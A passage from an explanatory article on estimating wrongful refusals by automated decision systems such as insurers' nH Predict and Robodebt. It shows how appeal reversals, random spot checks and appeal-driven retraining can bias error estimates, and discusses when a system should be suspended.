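|---|---|---|---|---|
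| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Kaiser's Medicare Advantage plans, 2024 | 1.6% | 51.0% | 0.8% | 99.2% |
| Traditional Medicare, 2022 | 6.4% | 28.7% | 1.8% | 95.4% |
| nH Predict, as the lawsuit alleges | 0.2% | 90% | 0.2% | 99.98% |

The last row shows why the alleged 90% error rate doesn't follow from the reversals, even if every figure in the complaint is correct. According to the complaint, only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversals are compatible with almost any error rate.

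Appeal success rates are also an unsafe basis for ranking insurers. In 2024, they ranged from 51.0% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. Centene may have wrongly refused more people, its patients may have appealed only when they had a strong case, or Kaiser may have been more reluctant to admit mistakes.

Becker's Payer Issues' *Where prior authorization stands* reports that Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of the refusals that patients appealed in 2025. The drop from the earlier figure of 80.7% doesn't show that insurers changed how they decide, because the two figures come from different sets of data.

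### Narrowing the range

The range narrows a little if we assume that people who appeal are at least as likely to have a good case as those who don't. The overall share of wrong refusals then can't be higher than the share of appeals that succeed, which lowers the upper limit for Medicare Advantage from 97.8% to 80.7%. The assumption is plausible because people with hopeless cases have less reason to appeal, but it could fail if the patients with the strongest claims are too ill to fill in the forms.

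Reviewing a random sample of uncontested refusals gives a much better estimate of wrongful refusals than appeals alone. Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals, patients appeal 1,000 of them, and reviewers reverse 800. Based on the appeals alone, the number of wrongful refusals could be anywhere from 800 to 9,800. The insurer then reviews a random 300 of the 9,000 uncontested refusals and finds that 30 were wrong. That suggests about 900 wrongful refusals among the 9,000, or 1,700 in all. Allowing for chance in the sample, the total is probably between about 1,440 and 2,050. The 300 extra reviews narrow the range from 90 percentage points of all refusals to about six.

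Spot checks are most useful here, but without the doctor's notes that a patient might have sent with an appeal, the checkers would miss some errors and the estimate would be too low. The insurer should therefore invite every patient in the sample to send documents.

All these calculations assume that the reviewers were right. In Medicare Advantage, insurers decide the first appeal and have to pay for whatever they approve. They have little reason to reverse a sound refusal, so their reversals are fairly convincing, but their confirmations are less so. If some of the refusals they confirmed were also wrong, the upper limit rises to 100%.

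A refusal can also be wrong even when the software made no error. Suppose five of the eight successful appeals in the first example depended on doctors' notes missing from the original requests. Those patients needed the treatment all along, so the refusals were wrong, but even a perfect reader of the original files would have refused them.

### Using reversals to improve the system

The ICO tells organisations to monitor the results of reviews, because regular reversals may point to a fault in the system. A lack of reversals does not prove that the system works well, because there would also be none if people could not find the organisation's appeal form.

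The record of a reversal should show the reviewer's reasons and whether the organisation had the decisive fact, or could easily have asked for it, when it made the original decision. The right repair depends on why the decision was reversed. If patients keep winning appeals by sending the same kind of scan, the insurer should ask for the scan at the start and needn't change the software. If an employer supplied the wrong dates for one worker, someone should check the dates it gave for its other workers. If the reason is a bad design assumption, the organisation has to change the design and reopen the earlier decisions that relied on that assumption. Australia eventually did this with Robodebt, including for people who had never complained.

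Binns and Gallo suggested adding corrected decisions to the training data. This can go wrong if the decisive fact isn't in the data. Suppose 100 refused applicants gave identical answers on a form, and ten of them later prove that they have permanent jobs. The lender changes those ten labels from "refuse" to "approve" but adds no field for the type of contract. The training data now contain 100 identical records with two different labels. A retrained model can only treat the whole group as slightly less risky, which may not help the next applicant with a permanent job and may help some without one. The lender has to collect the type of contract from everyone, including the people it approved.

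### When only those who appeal correct the data

If a model learns from appeals, what it learns depends partly on who appeals. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people in each of two districts, and 200 of the refusals in each district are wrong. One district has a free advice centre, so 40% of the wrongly refused people there appeal, compared with 10% in the other. For simplicity, only wrongly refused people appeal, and every appeal succeeds.

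| | District with an advice centre | District without one |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Corrected on appeal | 80 | 20 |
| Apparent error rate | 8% | 2% |
| Wrong refusals found by checking a random tenth of the rest | 12 | 18 |
| Estimated wrong refusals | 80 + 120 = 200 | 20 + 180 = 200 |

If the lender treats every uncontested refusal as correct, it will record four times as many mistakes in the first district. A model retrained on those records could become more lenient in that district but change little in the other, even though it had treated both equally badly before. Unequal access to appeals would then lead to unequal automated decisions, affecting even applicants who knew nothing about appeals.

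Training only on the cases that reached a reviewer doesn't solve the problem. In this example every reviewed refusal was wrong, so the lender would conclude that it should never refuse anyone.

The random check in the table corrects the bias because the lender knows that each uncontested refusal had a one in ten chance of being selected. Each error the check finds therefore represents ten. The 12 errors in the first district represent 120 and the 18 in the second represent 180, and adding the successful appeals gives 200 errors in each district. Real samples would vary around these averages. The lender couldn't make the same adjustment with appeals alone, because it would need to know what share of wrongly refused people appeal, and it can't know that without finding the ones who don't.

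### When to stop the system

The number of reversals is a poor guide to whether an organisation should suspend its system. An insurer could reverse thousands of refusals because doctors keep forgetting to attach a form. Suspending the software would delay everyone's treatment without fixing the missing forms. But a single reversal can show that an agency has been calculating every part-time worker's debt in a way the law doesn't allow. The agency should then stop issuing the debts at once, before it knows how many are wrong, because each new letter may demand money from someone who owes nothing.
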